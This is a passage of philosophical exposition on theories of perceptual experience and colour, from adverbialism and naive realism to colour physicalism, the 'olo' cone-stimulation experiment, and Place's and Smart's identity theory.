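D'Ambrosio's solution adapts the philosopher Graeme Forbes's account of "seek". When John seeks a dragon, there is no dragon that he seeks, but his search is a dragon-search, a kind of search that can succeed only if he finds a dragon. D'Ambrosio treats perceiving as an activity that can likewise succeed or fail. The report of a brown square and a green triangle is true if S's perceiving is of a kind that can succeed only when there really are a brown square and a green triangle that S perceives. Perceiving that can succeed only with a brown triangle and a green square is of another kind, so one report can be true when the other is false. The inference from a brown square to something brown is also valid, because nobody can successfully perceive a brown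 square without perceiving something brown.

This deals with Jackson's cases, though it may allow too many inferences. Nobody can successfully perceive a glass of water without perceiving a glass of H₂O, so on this account anyone who hallucinates a glass of water also hallucinates a glass of H₂O. D'Ambrosio's version also resembles intentionalism more than the older adverbialism did, because it gives experiences conditions that the world may or may not meet.

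Gow (2023), in *Beyond adverbialism*, argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to the adverbs and that Jackson's problem arises for the adverbialist's metaphysics as well as for the wording. An example from Byrne (2023), in *Papineau on Sensory Experience*, shows how. Byrne is criticizing David Papineau, who holds a view close to adverbialism on which experiences are intrinsic qualities of people. When S sees a banana beside a lemon, S has the quality that goes with seeing yellow. But S is one person and can't have the same quality twice, so Papineau needs another way to account for the two yellow things. He could say that two groups of nerve cells have the quality, a suggestion Byrne credits to Adam Pautz. That would supply two bearers, but experiences would no longer be simply qualities of the whole person.

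Panayot Butchvarov had a different worry, which was that an experience of a leaf seems to be *of* something, but "S senses greenly" mentions nothing for it to be of. The adverbialist may answer that an experience is of a leaf if a leaf caused it. Butchvarov replied that carbon monoxide can cause a headache, but nobody would say the headache is a consciousness of carbon monoxide.

### Intentionalism

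Intentionalists explain this directedness by treating experience as a kind of representation. In their view, S's experience represents that there is something green on the wall, which may be true or false. If the wall is green, the experience is accurate. If the wall is white and the light is green, the experience misrepresents a real wall. If S is hallucinating a green patch, the experience represents a patch where there is none. A false experience of green does not require anything green in the mind, just as a newspaper's false report of a fire does not require a fire anywhere.

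Intentionalism developed partly from David Armstrong and George Pitcher's proposal that perceiving is acquiring beliefs. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a problem for that proposal. Two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them and so does not believe they are unequal. Most intentionalists therefore hold that experience represents things in its own way, whatever the person believes.

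Intentionalists can easily distinguish Jackson's two experiences. One of them represents that there is an x that is brown and square and a y that is green and triangular, and the variables keep each colour with its shape. Crane and Grzankowski argue that intentionalists must still solve the other half of the problem, which is to explain why an experience of something red and round must also be an experience of something red. It isn't enough that the second content follows from the first, because an experience doesn't represent everything that follows from its content. If there is something red, it follows that there is something red and two plus two is four, but nobody's visual experience represents arithmetic. Crane and Grzankowski find similar gaps in every major theory and conclude that the many-property problem can't be used to decide between them. They are right about the inferences,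 but intentionalists still explain more simply how the two experiences differ.

Intentionalists have a harder time explaining why experience feels like anything, since people can believe or hope that a wall is green without its looking green to them. Some intentionalists take it as a basic fact that perceptual representation has phenomenal character. Others, including Ned Block and Sydney Shoemaker, think that an experience has narrow qualia in addition to what it represents. Intentionalism by itself therefore does not settle whether narrow qualia exist.

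### The transparency of experience

Opponents of narrow qualia often appeal to what happens when people examine their experience. Harman imagines Eloise looking at a tree. She experiences all the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, not of her experience. He predicts that readers who look at a tree and try to attend to their experience will find only more features of the tree. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, the claim that attending to an experience reveals the things experienced and nothing else.

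Narrow qualia, if they exist, are the "mental paint" of an experience. Harman thinks that people can attend to the paint of a picture but not to mental paint. On his view, people who believe they have noticed a green quality of their experience have noticed only the green that the experience represents.

The claim that attention reveals nothing else is open to doubt. Someone who takes off their glasses in front of a snowy churchyard notices a change, but the churchyard does not seem to have changed. They seem to notice something about how they are seeing. Tye answers that the blurred experience represents less about where the edges are, so the change is still in what the experience represents.

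Papineau accepts that the attempt to attend to paint fails, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, Papineau (2023) writes that "it's all paint", so experience contains nothing else for attention to shift from. On this view, an experience does represent the world, but only as ink represents Elvis, through connections that the ink might not have had. Byrne replies that this gives a strange account of what people attend to. Suppose S is attending to the colour of a yellow ball when God destroys the ball but keeps S's visual system exactly as it was. S notices no change and reports attending to the ball's colour all along. If S attended to one feature throughout, Papineau has to say that it was a quality of S, not the ball's colour.

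Byrne's example makes Papineau's view hard to accept, but transparency does not refute it. Transparency is an observation about how experience seems when people attend to it, and they may not notice every quality their experience has. It does weaken the claim that people can simply observe narrow qualia in themselves.

### Whether a quality that nothing has can explain a hallucination

To someone who hallucinates green, greenness seems to be present. An intentionalist who believes in neither sense-data nor narrow qualia has to explain this even though nothing present is green. According to the notes *Johnston on hallucination and direct realism*, Mark Johnston explains it with what he calls a sensible profile, a complex of qualities and relations. Someone who sees a scene is aware of particular things that have these qualities, whereas someone who has a matching hallucination is aware of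 the profile alone. This fits a difference between qualities and things, since a person could learn what an unfamiliar colour is like by hallucinating it but could not become acquainted with an unfamiliar person that way.

Sethi (2021) objects that an abstract quality cannot explain why colour seems present here and now. Price said that people sense an instance of redness, not redness in general, and Sethi thinks neither representation nor awareness of uninstantiated qualities captures this. She thinks narrow qualia also fail, because a quality other than redness can't explain why it is redness that seems present. *Perception and illusion* (Pautz 2024) reports her related objection that an experience can teach someone what a colour is like only if the colour is actually present in it. These objections are serious, but they come close to the Phenomenal Principle, which intentionalists dispute.

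Intentionalists can also do without Johnston's relation to an abstract quality. Crane, in *Awareness of Properties*, proposes that a hallucination represents qualities and makes the person aware of objects too, in a sense that does not require a relation. This has the further advantage of avoiding the many-property problem. D'Ambrosio points out that the problem returns for anyone who explains experience as a relation to qualities that nothing has. If S is aware only of brownness, squareness, greenness and triangularity, the list of qualities is again the same for both of Jackson's experiences.

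Papineau thinks that no version of intentionalism can work if it identifies the conscious character of an experience with what it represents. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, quotes his 2021 book as calling the presence of abstract qualities in experience "little better than magic". His general argument is short:

1. When someone has a conscious sensory property, this is a concrete fact with causes and effects.
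2. When someone has a representational property, this is an abstract fact, which can't be a cause or an effect.
3. So conscious sensory properties are not representational properties.

The second premise is the controversial one. Pautz (2023) questions it in two ways in *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*. First, representing something as round may not involve a relation to an abstract entity called roundness, because there may be no such entities. Second, even if it does, the state of representing may have effects because it depends on a brain state that has them. Byrne adds that facts involving numbers seem to have causes. For example, the number of bangs was three because an explosion occurred in a cavity that produced echoes.

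Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, answers that science has discovered no cause that consists in a relation to an abstract entity which nothing present instantiates. Physicists describe causes with numbers, but he thinks the causes can be described without them. In Byrne's case, we could say there was a bang, then another and then another. Papineau also doubts that Pautz can explain representation without mentioning what is represented. But if states that depend on brain states can be causes, as Papineau accepts for other mental properties, he needs a strong reason to exclude representation. His reason is a generalisation from science, and an intentionalist can reasonably regard experience as an exception to it.

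Pautz has his own argument against Papineau. Suppose someone has an experience of a round orange moving to the right. Pautz thinks nobody could say what this experience is without mentioning roundness and movement, just as nobody could define the Japanese flag without mentioning something round. An intentionalist can say that the experience represents roundness and movement, even if nothing round is there. On the physicalist version of Papineau's view, having the experience is only having certain nerve cells fire in a certain pattern, and a full description of that pattern need not mention a round thing or the appearance of one.

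Papineau admits that this goes against common sense, and tries to weaken the intuition. If S sees an orange to the left of a box, it may seem obvious that one part of the experience is to the left of another. But if the box is further away than the orange, it is much less obvious that one part of the experience is further away. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin at arm's length covers it exactly in both places, and the coin looks the same size. These cases work well against the view that parts of experience literally have shapes and sizes, but less well against Pautz, who says only that experience represents shapes and sizes.

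Pautz's own view is hard for a naturalist to accept for a different reason. He imagines a duplicate of S's brain that forms by chance in an otherwise empty universe. If experience depends only on the brain, the duplicate has S's experience of the orange too, although it has never interacted with anything round. Pautz concludes that its relation to roundness can't be physical. An intentionalist who wants a physical relation can say that a state represents roundness because round things normally cause it, but then the duplicate doesn't share S's experience. Papineau finds it odd that the same brain state should feel different merely because its distant causes differ. A further question, which matters most to illusionists, is how a brain could represent a quality that nothing has.

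### Naive realism

Naive realists think that seeing, like kicking, is a relation to something that exists. Fulkerson (2024) explains in *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* that, on this view, when S sees a yellow pencil, S's experience consists in a relation to that pencil and its properties. Naive realists agree with Price that the pencil looks yellow because S is aware of an actual instance of yellow, but they locate that instance on the pencil. S could not have this experience without the pencil.

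A hallucination of a pencil must therefore be something else. Naive realists deny that experiences S cannot tell apart must be of the same specific kind. Similarly, a wax lemon is not a lemon, even if nobody can tell it from a real one. For naive realists, when it seems to S that there is a pencil, either S sees one or S is in a state that S can't tell from seeing one. The view is called "disjunctivism" because of this "or".

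Critics try to show that whatever goes on in the hallucination makes the relation to the pencil idle. They call this the screening-off objection, and it runs as follows:

1. A surgeon could in principle produce in S, with no pencil present, the same brain state that S has when seeing a pencil.
2. Because the immediate cause is the same, this produces an experience of some kind H, which needs nothing outside the brain.
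3. The same brain state occurs when S sees a pencil, so an experience of kind H occurs then too.
4. In the hallucination, H is enough to explain why things seem to S as they do and why S reaches for a pencil.
5. So H is enough to explain this when S sees a pencil, and the relation to the pencil explains nothing further.

A naive realist could deny that the same brain state always produces the same kind of experience, but this looks desperate if experiences are part of nature. The British philosopher M. G. F. Martin instead replied in 2004 by accepting that there is a kind H common to seeing a pencil and to a hallucination with the same immediate cause. He held that in the hallucination, S's state has no positive conscious character beyond S's inability to tell by reflection that it isn't a case of seeing a pencil. S also cannot tell this when S does see a pencil, because the state then is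 a case of seeing one.

The common kind explains behaviour only by way of what seeing would explain, so it depends on the explanatory power of seeing and can't take that power away. In Martin's example, James is afraid of spiders and shrieks when he hallucinates one. He shrieks because he can't tell his situation from seeing a spider, and seeing a spider would make him shriek.

Martin's reply makes naive realism consistent, but many find its account of hallucination too minimal. A hallucination of green seems to have a character of its own, and Martin describes it only by what the person can't find out. *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities* defends a similarly minimal "Null View", on which hallucination presents neither objects nor qualities. The view rests partly on the principle that experience makes us aware of a quality only by presenting an instance of it. Its defender can therefore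 accept much of what Price and Sethi say about ordinary seeing, but deny that a hallucinator is aware of any quality at all.

Papineau objects, among other things, that naive realists have to posit conscious differences that nobody can detect from the inside. They also have trouble explaining how we see things long past, such as a star that may no longer exist. After-images are another problem. They move with the eyes, so people can usually tell them from a green patch on the wall, and "a state that S can't tell from seeing a green patch" does not describe them. A naive realist has to say that having a green after-image is like seeing a green patch only in some respects, and then explain this likeness without appealing to a green thing or a felt quality that both experiences share.

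The table compares the theories for a green leaf. It takes for granted that leaves are green.

| Theory | What must exist when someone sees a green leaf | What must exist when someone hallucinates one | Is anything green in the hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-datum theory | The leaf, a green sense-datum and awareness of the sense-datum | A green sense-datum and awareness of it | Yes, the sense-datum |
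| Adverbialism | The leaf and a sensing that occurs greenly, which the leaf causes | A sensing that occurs greenly, with some other cause | No, but on the usual version the sensing has a felt quality |
| Intentionalism | The leaf and an experience that represents it as green | An experience that represents a green leaf; on Johnston's version, also a profile of qualities | No, and intentionalists disagree about whether the experience has narrow qualia |
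| Naive realism | The green leaf and a relation of awareness between the person and the leaf | On Martin's version, a state that the person cannot tell from seeing a green leaf | No |

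## Whether colours exist outside experience

A green after-image is puzzling because nothing on the wall is green. A green leaf raises the same puzzle if, as many scientists have held, leaves are not green either. Galileo thought that colours exist only in the creatures that perceive them, so without animals there would be no colours. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought it "almost a truism to say that color is a sensation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If they are right, inferring from a leaf's green look that something outside experience is green is as mistaken as inferring from Macbeth's hallucination that there is a dagger. Naive realists, who locate the green on the leaf, would also be wrong.

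Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, ask whether tomatoes have the distinctive property they appear to have in good light, and what that property is. They say these questions are about a property that things appear to have, whatever people mean by the word "red", just as asking what people can digest is different from asking what they call "food". Someone can coherently answer no to the first question, but colour illusions would then be the norm.

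### From a tomato to the brain

Daylight is a mixture of wavelengths. A ripe tomato absorbs most of the shorter ones and reflects much more of the longer ones. Its surface reflectance is the proportion of light that it is disposed to reflect at each wavelength. If I(λ) is the intensity of the incoming light at wavelength λ, and R(λ) is the tomato's reflectance at that wavelength, the tomato reflects light of intensity I(λ) × R(λ).

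In the eye, this light excites three types of cone, labelled L, M and S for long, medium and short wavelengths. A single cone cannot distinguish a change of wavelength from a change of intensity, a limitation that *It's not easy seeing green* calls the principle of univariance. A dim light at the wavelength a cone absorbs best can have exactly the same effect on it as a brighter light at another wavelength. The visual system therefore has to compare the responses of different types of cone to tell wavelength from intensity.

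According to opponent-process theory, it makes two comparisons that matter for hue. In a simplified version, with each letter standing for the output of one type of cone:

- The red-green signal is L − M. Things look reddish when it is positive and greenish when it is negative.
- The yellow-blue signal is (L + M) − S. Things look yellowish when it is positive and bluish when it is negative.

Outputs of 60, 40 and 100, for example, give 20 on the first comparison and 0 on the second, which signals a red with no yellow or blue in it.

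No cone detects a colour by itself. In *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018) aimed spots of light at individual cones and asked people what they saw. People consistently reported white when most L and M cones were stimulated, and reported a hue for only a smaller group.

When someone carries a tomato from a sunny garden into a lamplit kitchen, the light coming from it changes, but it looks much the same colour. Vision scientists call this colour constancy, and their explanations usually involve the light from the whole scene. They refer to light, surfaces and cells, but not to redness as something further. Someone who thinks the tomato is red must therefore either identify redness with one of these or add it as something extra.

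### Surfaces that match and people who disagree

Each of the three types of cone adds up the light it absorbs across all wavelengths, so a surface affects colour vision only through three totals. Many different reflectances produce the same three totals. Surfaces that differ in reflectance but match in colour under a given light are called metamers. Byrne and Hilbert show four objects with very different reflectance curves that would match in one standard light. Metamers seem to be uncommon among natural objects, but dyes and screens often produce them. For example, a screen can match single-wavelength yellow light by mixing red and green light. Things that look exactly the same colour therefore need not share any simple physical property.

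The hues also have a structure that is not apparent from the physics of light. Yellow is called a unique hue because one shade of it looks neither reddish nor greenish. Red, green and blue are also unique hues. Orange is a binary hue because every shade of it looks both reddish and yellowish. Purple, turquoise and olive are also binary. In the laboratory, people with normal colour vision can adjust a light until it looks yellow and neither reddish nor greenish.

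People with normal colour vision differ over which light looks unique green, a green with no hint of blue or yellow. In a 1968 study that Byrne and Hilbert describe, 50 such people placed it anywhere from 490 to 520 nanometres. This is a wide range, since a light only 15 nanometres from someone's unique green already looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Some of the variation comes from pigments in the lens and retina that filter the light before it reaches the cones, and some comes from the cones themselves, because people carry different versions of the gene for the L-cone pigment. Colours may also look slightly different to each of a person's eyes, and purple things look redder as the lens yellows with age.

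A theory of colour has to say whether any of these people are right about which light is purely green.

### Colours as ways of reflecting light

Byrne and Hilbert defend physicalism about colour, the view that colours are physical properties. They argue that if people often see colours correctly, colour must be a property of surfaces, because surfaces look coloured. It must stay the same when the lighting changes, because a tomato still looks red when brought indoors. It must also help cause the experience of colour, and the visual system must be able to recover it from the outputs of the cones. Reflectance meets all these conditions.

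Metamers show that red can't be one particular reflectance. Byrne and Hilbert therefore identify each colour, even the most exact shade, with a type of reflectance, which is a set of reflectances whose graphs may look quite different. A physicist would have no reason to group them together, but it doesn't follow that the grouping exists only in the mind. Rubies would have reflected light in one of these ways even if nobody had evolved to see them.

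Byrne and Hilbert's theory needs a further adjustment to cover stoplights and glasses of beer, whose colours depend on light that they emit or let through. They replace reflectance with productance, the light that leaves a surface as a proportion of the light that falls on it. If, at a given wavelength, a surface reflects a fraction r of incoming light of intensity i and emits light of intensity e, its productance is (ri + e) / i. With r = 0.1, i = 100 and e = 50, this is 0.6. In dimmer light, with i = 20, it rises to 2.6, because the surface still emits the same amount of light. Productance is always relative to a chosen light, but a stoplight has its productance relative to that light whatever light is actually shining on it.

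The main difficulty is the structure of the hues. The American philosopher C. L. Hardin argued that if yellow and orange are physical properties, we must be able to describe in physical terms what makes yellow unique and orange binary. Nothing in the reflectance curves seems to correspond to this difference. Purple also looks more like blue than like green, but the curve of a typical purple surface is not obviously more like that of a blue surface than that of a green one.

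Byrne and Hilbert answer that experience represents surfaces as having four quantities, R, Y, G and B, in certain proportions. Something that looks orange might look 60% R and 40% Y, and something that looks purple 55% R and 45% B. Purple resembles blue because both involve B, and green is a unique hue because a surface can look 100% G. They define each quantity physically. A surface has some R, for example, if it would reflect light that excites L cones more than M cones when lit with equal energy at every wavelength.

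This recovers the structure, though only by referring to the human eye. Whether a surface reflects light that would excite one type of cone more than another is a physical fact about the surface, but only someone interested in human vision would pick it out. This conflicts with Hardin's demand for a purely physical description of the structure, but surfaces could still be coloured, since a property can be real even if it interests only the creatures that detect it.

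Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, raise a different objection. People can tell just by looking whether two things appear to be the same colour. If appearing red were appearing to have a certain type of reflectance, they argue, people would have to find out which types of reflectance normally cause their experiences before they could tell this. A physicalist can reply that people can recognise a property without knowing what it is, just as they could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry. This reply is plausible for the colours things have, but their objection concerns the colours things appear to have, and many people think nothing about these can be hidden from the person looking.

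Physicalists also have to explain the disagreement over unique green. Hardin imagined two colleagues who pick different chips from a set as the purely green one, and thought only a convention could settle which chip it is. Byrne and Hilbert reply that a convention can settle how people use the words "unique green", but not whether a chip is as it looks. They accept that if one of the chips is unique green, many people with normal vision see it slightly wrong. Those people still see green things as green, and errors about exact shades are no more alarming than errors about exact angles. People whose two eyes form images of different sizes misjudge whether a surface directly faces them, but nobody concludes from this that surfaces have no orientation.

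However, there are other tests for orientation, and Byrne and Hilbert admit that there are none for exact shades. They add that we can have good reason to think that some chip is unique green without knowing which, just as we can know that Professor Plum has been murdered without knowing who did it. But a murder usually leaves a body as evidence, whereas the only evidence that any chip is unique green is how the chips look, and observers disagree about that.

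### Colours as dispositions to look coloured

Dispositionalists avoid this by including the observer in the definition of colour. In a simple version, to be yellow is to be disposed to look yellow to typical people in daylight. A lemon in a closed refrigerator is yellow because it would look yellow if someone took it out. Two metamers that match in daylight have the same colour even though their reflectances differ. On this view, most ordinary statements about colours are true. The view also explains why looking is the best way to find out what colour something is.

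Dispositionalism needs a principled way to choose which observers and conditions determine an object's colour. The choice hardly matters for whether lemons are yellow, but there is no typical observer who could settle an object's exact shade. A dispositionalist can say that a colour chip is unique green (neither bluish nor yellowish) for one person and bluish for another, so both are right. The chip then has an exact colour only relative to an observer.

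Byrne and Hilbert object that dispositionalism is unmotivated. Square things are disposed to look square, but nobody infers from this that squareness is a disposition to look square, so a dispositionalist has to explain why colour is different. Metamers and the disagreement over unique green give some support to the idea that colour is different, but Byrne and Hilbert can explain both within their own theory.

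Boghossian and Velleman argue that the most direct version of the dispositional view, on which experience presents colour as a disposition, is circular. If a tomato that looks red to S looks disposed to look red, then the second "look red" must also mean "look disposed to look red", and so on without end. Not all circular definitions are faulty. Calling courage a disposition to act courageously is circular but true, and so is "Sam is the father of Sam's children". But Boghossian and Velleman think the definition of red is more like "Sam is the father of Sam's father", which is impossible because Sam would be his own grandfather. The content of the experience would have to contain itself as a part, so S could never see which colour the tomato has.

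The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke avoided the circle by introducing a second quality, red′ (pronounced "red prime"), which belongs to a region of the visual field. A tomato is red if it is disposed to appear in a red′ region. Boghossian and Velleman reply that people would then see two sets of colours, those of objects and those of the visual field, but they see only one. Pain does fit Peacocke's description. Someone who pricks a finger feels the pain in the finger and regards the pin only as its cause, whereas the pin's silvery colour seems to be in the pin.

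They also appeal to the experience of turning on the light in a dark room. The colours of the furniture seem to have been there all along, hidden by the dark, rather than to come on with the light. This is not decisive, since a disposition would also have been there all along, and the light might simply allow it to show itself. But it does suggest that experience presents colours as qualities that objects have independently of anyone's looking.

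### Colours as simple properties of surfaces

Primitivists hold that colours are as they appear to be. In their view, redness is a simple quality of a tomato's surface and doesn't consist in anything more basic. We learn what redness is by looking at red things, and a physicist who measured their reflectance would learn something else. Primitivism therefore matches the way colours look more closely than physicalism or dispositionalism does.

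Primitivists like to compare colour to electric charge, which physicists also treat as basic. But physicists believe in charge because they need it to explain how things behave. They do not need a simple redness to explain why a tomato looks red, since its reflectance, the light and the cones in the eye already explain that. If the redness causes nothing, it is hard to see how anyone could perceive it, or why anyone should believe in it. The argument from causal closure therefore applies to the colours of objects as well as to the mind.

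A primitivist might answer that redness is a cause in the way that a brick's weight is. The weight can explain why a window broke, even though the brick's particles also explain it. But the brick's weight plausibly consists in facts about its particles, whereas primitive redness is not supposed to consist in anything physical. Primitivists therefore need to explain how the redness depends on the surface, and why this dependence isn't just one more law connecting physical things to something outside physics.

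### Colours that no surface has

Eliminativists about colour agree with primitivists about what redness would have to be and with physicists about what surfaces contain, and they conclude that tomatoes are not red. Hardin reached this conclusion partly because no cause of colour experience outside the nervous system has a structure that matches the structure of unique and binary hues. Byrne and Hilbert observe that arguing that science has already shown tomatoes to be colourless begs the question, because if redness is a type of reflectance, science has found it. The eliminativist first has to show that colours are not physical properties.

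Boghossian and Velleman hold a form of eliminativism called projectivism, according to which colours are qualities of regions of the visual field that experience wrongly presents as qualities of objects. Their main evidence is an after-image. After a flashbulb goes off, someone sees a red spot over the photographer's face but has no impression that anything is really there. The spot seems to have a location without seeming to exist at that location. Boghossian and Velleman compare it to a coffee stain on a picture, which has a location on the picture but doesn't depict anything there. Intentionalists who reject narrow qualia would have to find something that the experience represents as red, though the person reports that nothing seems to be there.

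Byrne and Hilbert regard the after-image as an illusion. The experience represents a red patch at a certain place, but no red patch exists, "not even in some internal mental realm". Their view is compatible with S not being fooled, since S may experience a red patch while knowing that none is there, just as the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. The flashbulb case supports projectivism only if the experience itself, and not just S's knowledge, presents the spot as unreal. People's reports of after-images do not clearly settle whether it does.

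On the projectivist view, every statement that attributes a colour to an external object is false. Boghossian and Velleman explain why people rightly go on making such statements by comparing them to talk of the sun rising. The sun doesn't move around the earth, but people who speak as if it did can correctly predict when it will get light. Calling fire hydrants red and not blue is also useful, because the colour a thing appears to have in daylight, unlike its appearance in the dark, is a good guide to how it will look in other conditions. Boghossian and Velleman use an example from Wittgenstein to explain how people could experience objects as having colours they lack. If certain patches on leaves hurt whoever touched them, people would speak of "pain-patches" and might come to feel the pain as being in the leaf.

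Projectivists deny that the tomato is red and attribute the redness to something else. Byrne and Hilbert argue that nothing else is suitable. A brain state isn't red, and if it happened to have a colour, it would probably be the wrong one. A sense-datum could be red, but there is little reason to believe in sense-data. Boghossian and Velleman try to stay neutral about what the visual field is, allowing that it might consist of neural structures, or that talk about it might really describe ways of sensing. But their theory requires the visual field to have the colours, whatever it is. Byrne and Hilbert think the most defensible eliminativist says that nothing at all is coloured, just as a sceptic about witches says that nobody is a witch.

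### A colour that no surface could have

One experiment tests these positions on a colour that people cannot see in ordinary life. Any light that excites M cones normally excites L or S cones too, because their sensitivities overlap. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, got round this by aiming laser light at individual cones. They used a map showing the type of each of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each subject's retina. They tracked the eye's movements in infrared light while a visible laser delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses a second to the cones they wanted to excite. The subject stared at a fixed point and saw a small coloured square off to one side.

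When the laser targeted only M cones, subjects saw a colour that the researchers named "olo". Subjects called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish" and always gave it the top rating of 4 for saturation. They gave light of a similar hue and nearly a single wavelength an average rating of 2.9.

The stronger evidence comes from colour matching, in which a subject adjusts one patch of light until it looks the same as another. Five subjects made 222 matches to the colours the laser produced. They couldn't match undiluted olo, even with light of nearly a single wavelength, which is as saturated as ordinary light can be. All who tried had to add white light to olo first, and the diluted olo then matched light of between 501 and 512 nanometres. Undiluted olo therefore lies outside the normal range. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets, the square appeared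 in roughly the laser's ordinary colour.

Three of the five subjects were among the paper's authors, though they did not know which condition they were seeing. The researchers estimate that two-thirds of the light the cones captured went to neighbours of the intended cone, so nobody has yet seen what M cones alone would produce. Olo is also more clearly new in its saturation than in its hue, which the subjects could describe in ordinary words. The simplified opponent formulas are evidently only a first approximation, because they imply that pure M-cone activity would look yellowish green, whereas the subjects saw a hint of blue.

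On all four positions, there was a laser, a pattern of activity in the retina and an experience. They differ over whether anything was olo. A physicalist will probably say that nothing was, because no surface could reflect light that excites the cones in this way. On this view, the experience represented a familiar hue at a saturation that no surface has. Byrne and Hilbert set saturation aside in their account of the hues, so they would have to extend it to cover this case.

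A dispositionalist could say that the apparatus is disposed to look olo to the one person whose retina it is tracking, but by that standard a flashbulb would have the colour of the after-images it causes. If the standard is how things look to typical people in daylight, nothing is olo. A primitivist has to treat olo as a simple quality that no surface has, and explain how the subjects became aware of it without an instance to look at. An eliminativist needs no special account of olo, because on this view neither the olo square nor a tomato has the colour it appears to have. A projectivist would still say that a region of the visual field is olo, while a thoroughgoing eliminativist would say that nothing is.

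Olo therefore gives those who believe that surfaces are coloured a reason to accept that a person can experience a colour that nothing in the surroundings has. Eliminativists can ask why the same explanation should not apply to the red we see when we look at a tomato. A physicalist can fairly answer that the red appearance carries information about the tomato, while the appearance of olo carries information only about how someone programmed a laser.

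### Sellars's pink ice cube

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used a transparent pink ice cube to pose the general problem in 1962. The cube looks pink throughout, and so does every part of it that anyone can see, but according to physics it consists of particles that have no colour. Some properties of wholes are easy to explain by their parts. For example, a ladder is a ladder because its rungs and rails have the right shapes and are joined in the right way. But Sellars thought that pinkness could not consist in an arrangement of colourless parts.

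He concluded that scientists would eventually have to add something truly coloured to their account of what exists. *Sellars without homogeneity* defends this conclusion but abandons his reason for it, the claim that the cube's pink is homogeneous. Many readers have found that claim baffling, and it is a weak point. The cube also looks as if it has no gaps, but physicists have persuaded most people that it has gaps. If experience can leave these out, it can also present a complicated property as smooth and simple. A physicalist can then say that the cube is pink because of the wavelengths it lets through, which is a property of the whole cube and not of any particle.

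Sellars would not have been satisfied, because the account would still leave out the smooth pink that seems to be present. He did not think anyone could discover by inspection that ordinary ice cubes lack colour. Brandom (2026), in *Sellars’s Scientific Naturalism in “Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man”*, quotes him as calling "Physical objects are not really coloured" a "clumsy expression" of a more radical idea, that the coloured objects of common sense do not exist at all. The things physics describes exist in their place, and the pink has to be located elsewhere.

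In *Color Refigured*, McGinn holds that a physical object is only disposed to cause experiences of red, while a distinct "perceptual object" has the simple property of redness. This view preserves colour as it appears to us, but its defenders must explain what perceptual objects are and how they fit into a world made of particles, which is the same problem that sense-data raised.

The claim that colour is "in the mind", which many naturalists think settles the question, can mean two things. It can mean that something mental has the pink quality that the ice cube only seemed to have. Naturalists then have to explain how that quality fits into a brain made of the same colourless particles. Or it can mean only that people have experiences of pink, in which case nothing has the quality unless the cube is pink after all.

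## Attempts to find a place for qualia in the physical world

If nothing in the mind is pink or green, naturalists no longer have to find a coloured thing in the brain, but they still have to explain how the experience fits into the physical world. In 1956, Place proposed that an experience is a process in the brain, a view called the identity theory. Most later physicalists thought this theory left out what experiences are like, and they tried to show that this aspect of experience is also physical. This section uses "qualia" in the broad sense of phenomenal character, or what experiences are like.

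### Place's phenomenological fallacy

The physiologist Charles Sherrington could follow the chain of causes from sunlight entering the eye to electrical changes in the cortex. He was baffled that the person then sees a bright disc in a dome-shaped sky, a scene with no sign of a brain in it. He concluded that there must be two series of events, one physical and one mental. Place thought this argument rested on what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that people who describe how things look are describing the literal properties of objects on a kind of inner cinema screen. If that were so, a person who reports a green after-image would be reporting something green inside them.

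Place traced the fallacy to a false belief about which descriptions people learn first. Children first learn to recognise green things around them, and only later learn to describe their experiences, by reference to the things that usually cause them. On his paraphrase, someone who reports a green after-image is saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light. "Green" describes the patch of light they would normally be looking at, not anything present when they have the after-image.

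This makes the physiologist's job easier. If a stationary light appears to someone to move, the physiologist only has to show that the person's brain is undergoing the sort of process that normally occurs when people watch a moving light and that normally leads them to report one. Nothing in the brain has to move as the light seems to.

Place accepted that "experience" doesn't mean "brain process", since people can describe their aches without knowing that they have a brain. He thought experiences could still be brain processes, because "is" has two uses. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but we have to look at the table to find out whether "his table is an old packing case" is true. Similarly, a cloud is a mass of droplets, though the two words differ in meaning and nobody can see the cloud's shape from inside it.

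Correlation alone doesn't show that two things are the same thing. The tides are correlated with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks that a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases. Place said that we identify lightning with a motion of electric charges because the theory of electricity directly explains what people see when they report a flash. By this standard, the identity theory succeeds if brain processes explain what people report about their experiences. Place's critics think that something besides the reports also needs explaining.

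### Smart's reply about the after-image

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) defended the theory that sensations are brain processes against eight objections. One was that an after-image can't be a brain process, because it is yellowy-orange and a surgeon would find nothing yellowy-orange in the brain. Smart answered that he was identifying the brain process with the experience of having an after-image. He said that the experience isn't yellowy-orange, and that in a sense there is no such thing as the after-image.

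A harder objection, which Smart credited to the philosopher Max Black, concerns how people recognise their experiences. The morning star and the evening star are the same planet, but people recognise it by two different properties, its place in the morning sky and its place in the evening sky. If an experience is a brain process, people who know nothing about brains must recognise it by some other property, most obviously how it feels. The objector can then accept that the experience is physical but say that it has a non-physical property.

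Smart tried to do without this property. He argued that a person who reports an orange after-image means that there is "something going on" that resembles what happens when they are awake, with their eyes open, and see an orange in good light. He called such words topic-neutral because they leave open whether the "something" is in a brain or a soul. On this view, a person can report a brain process without knowing about brains, just as a person who says "someone is in the room" can truly report that the doctor is there without having heard of doctors. The speaker notices that two experiences are alike but doesn't say in what respect. Smart wasn't sure that people can do this, which is why he considered Black's objection the strongest.

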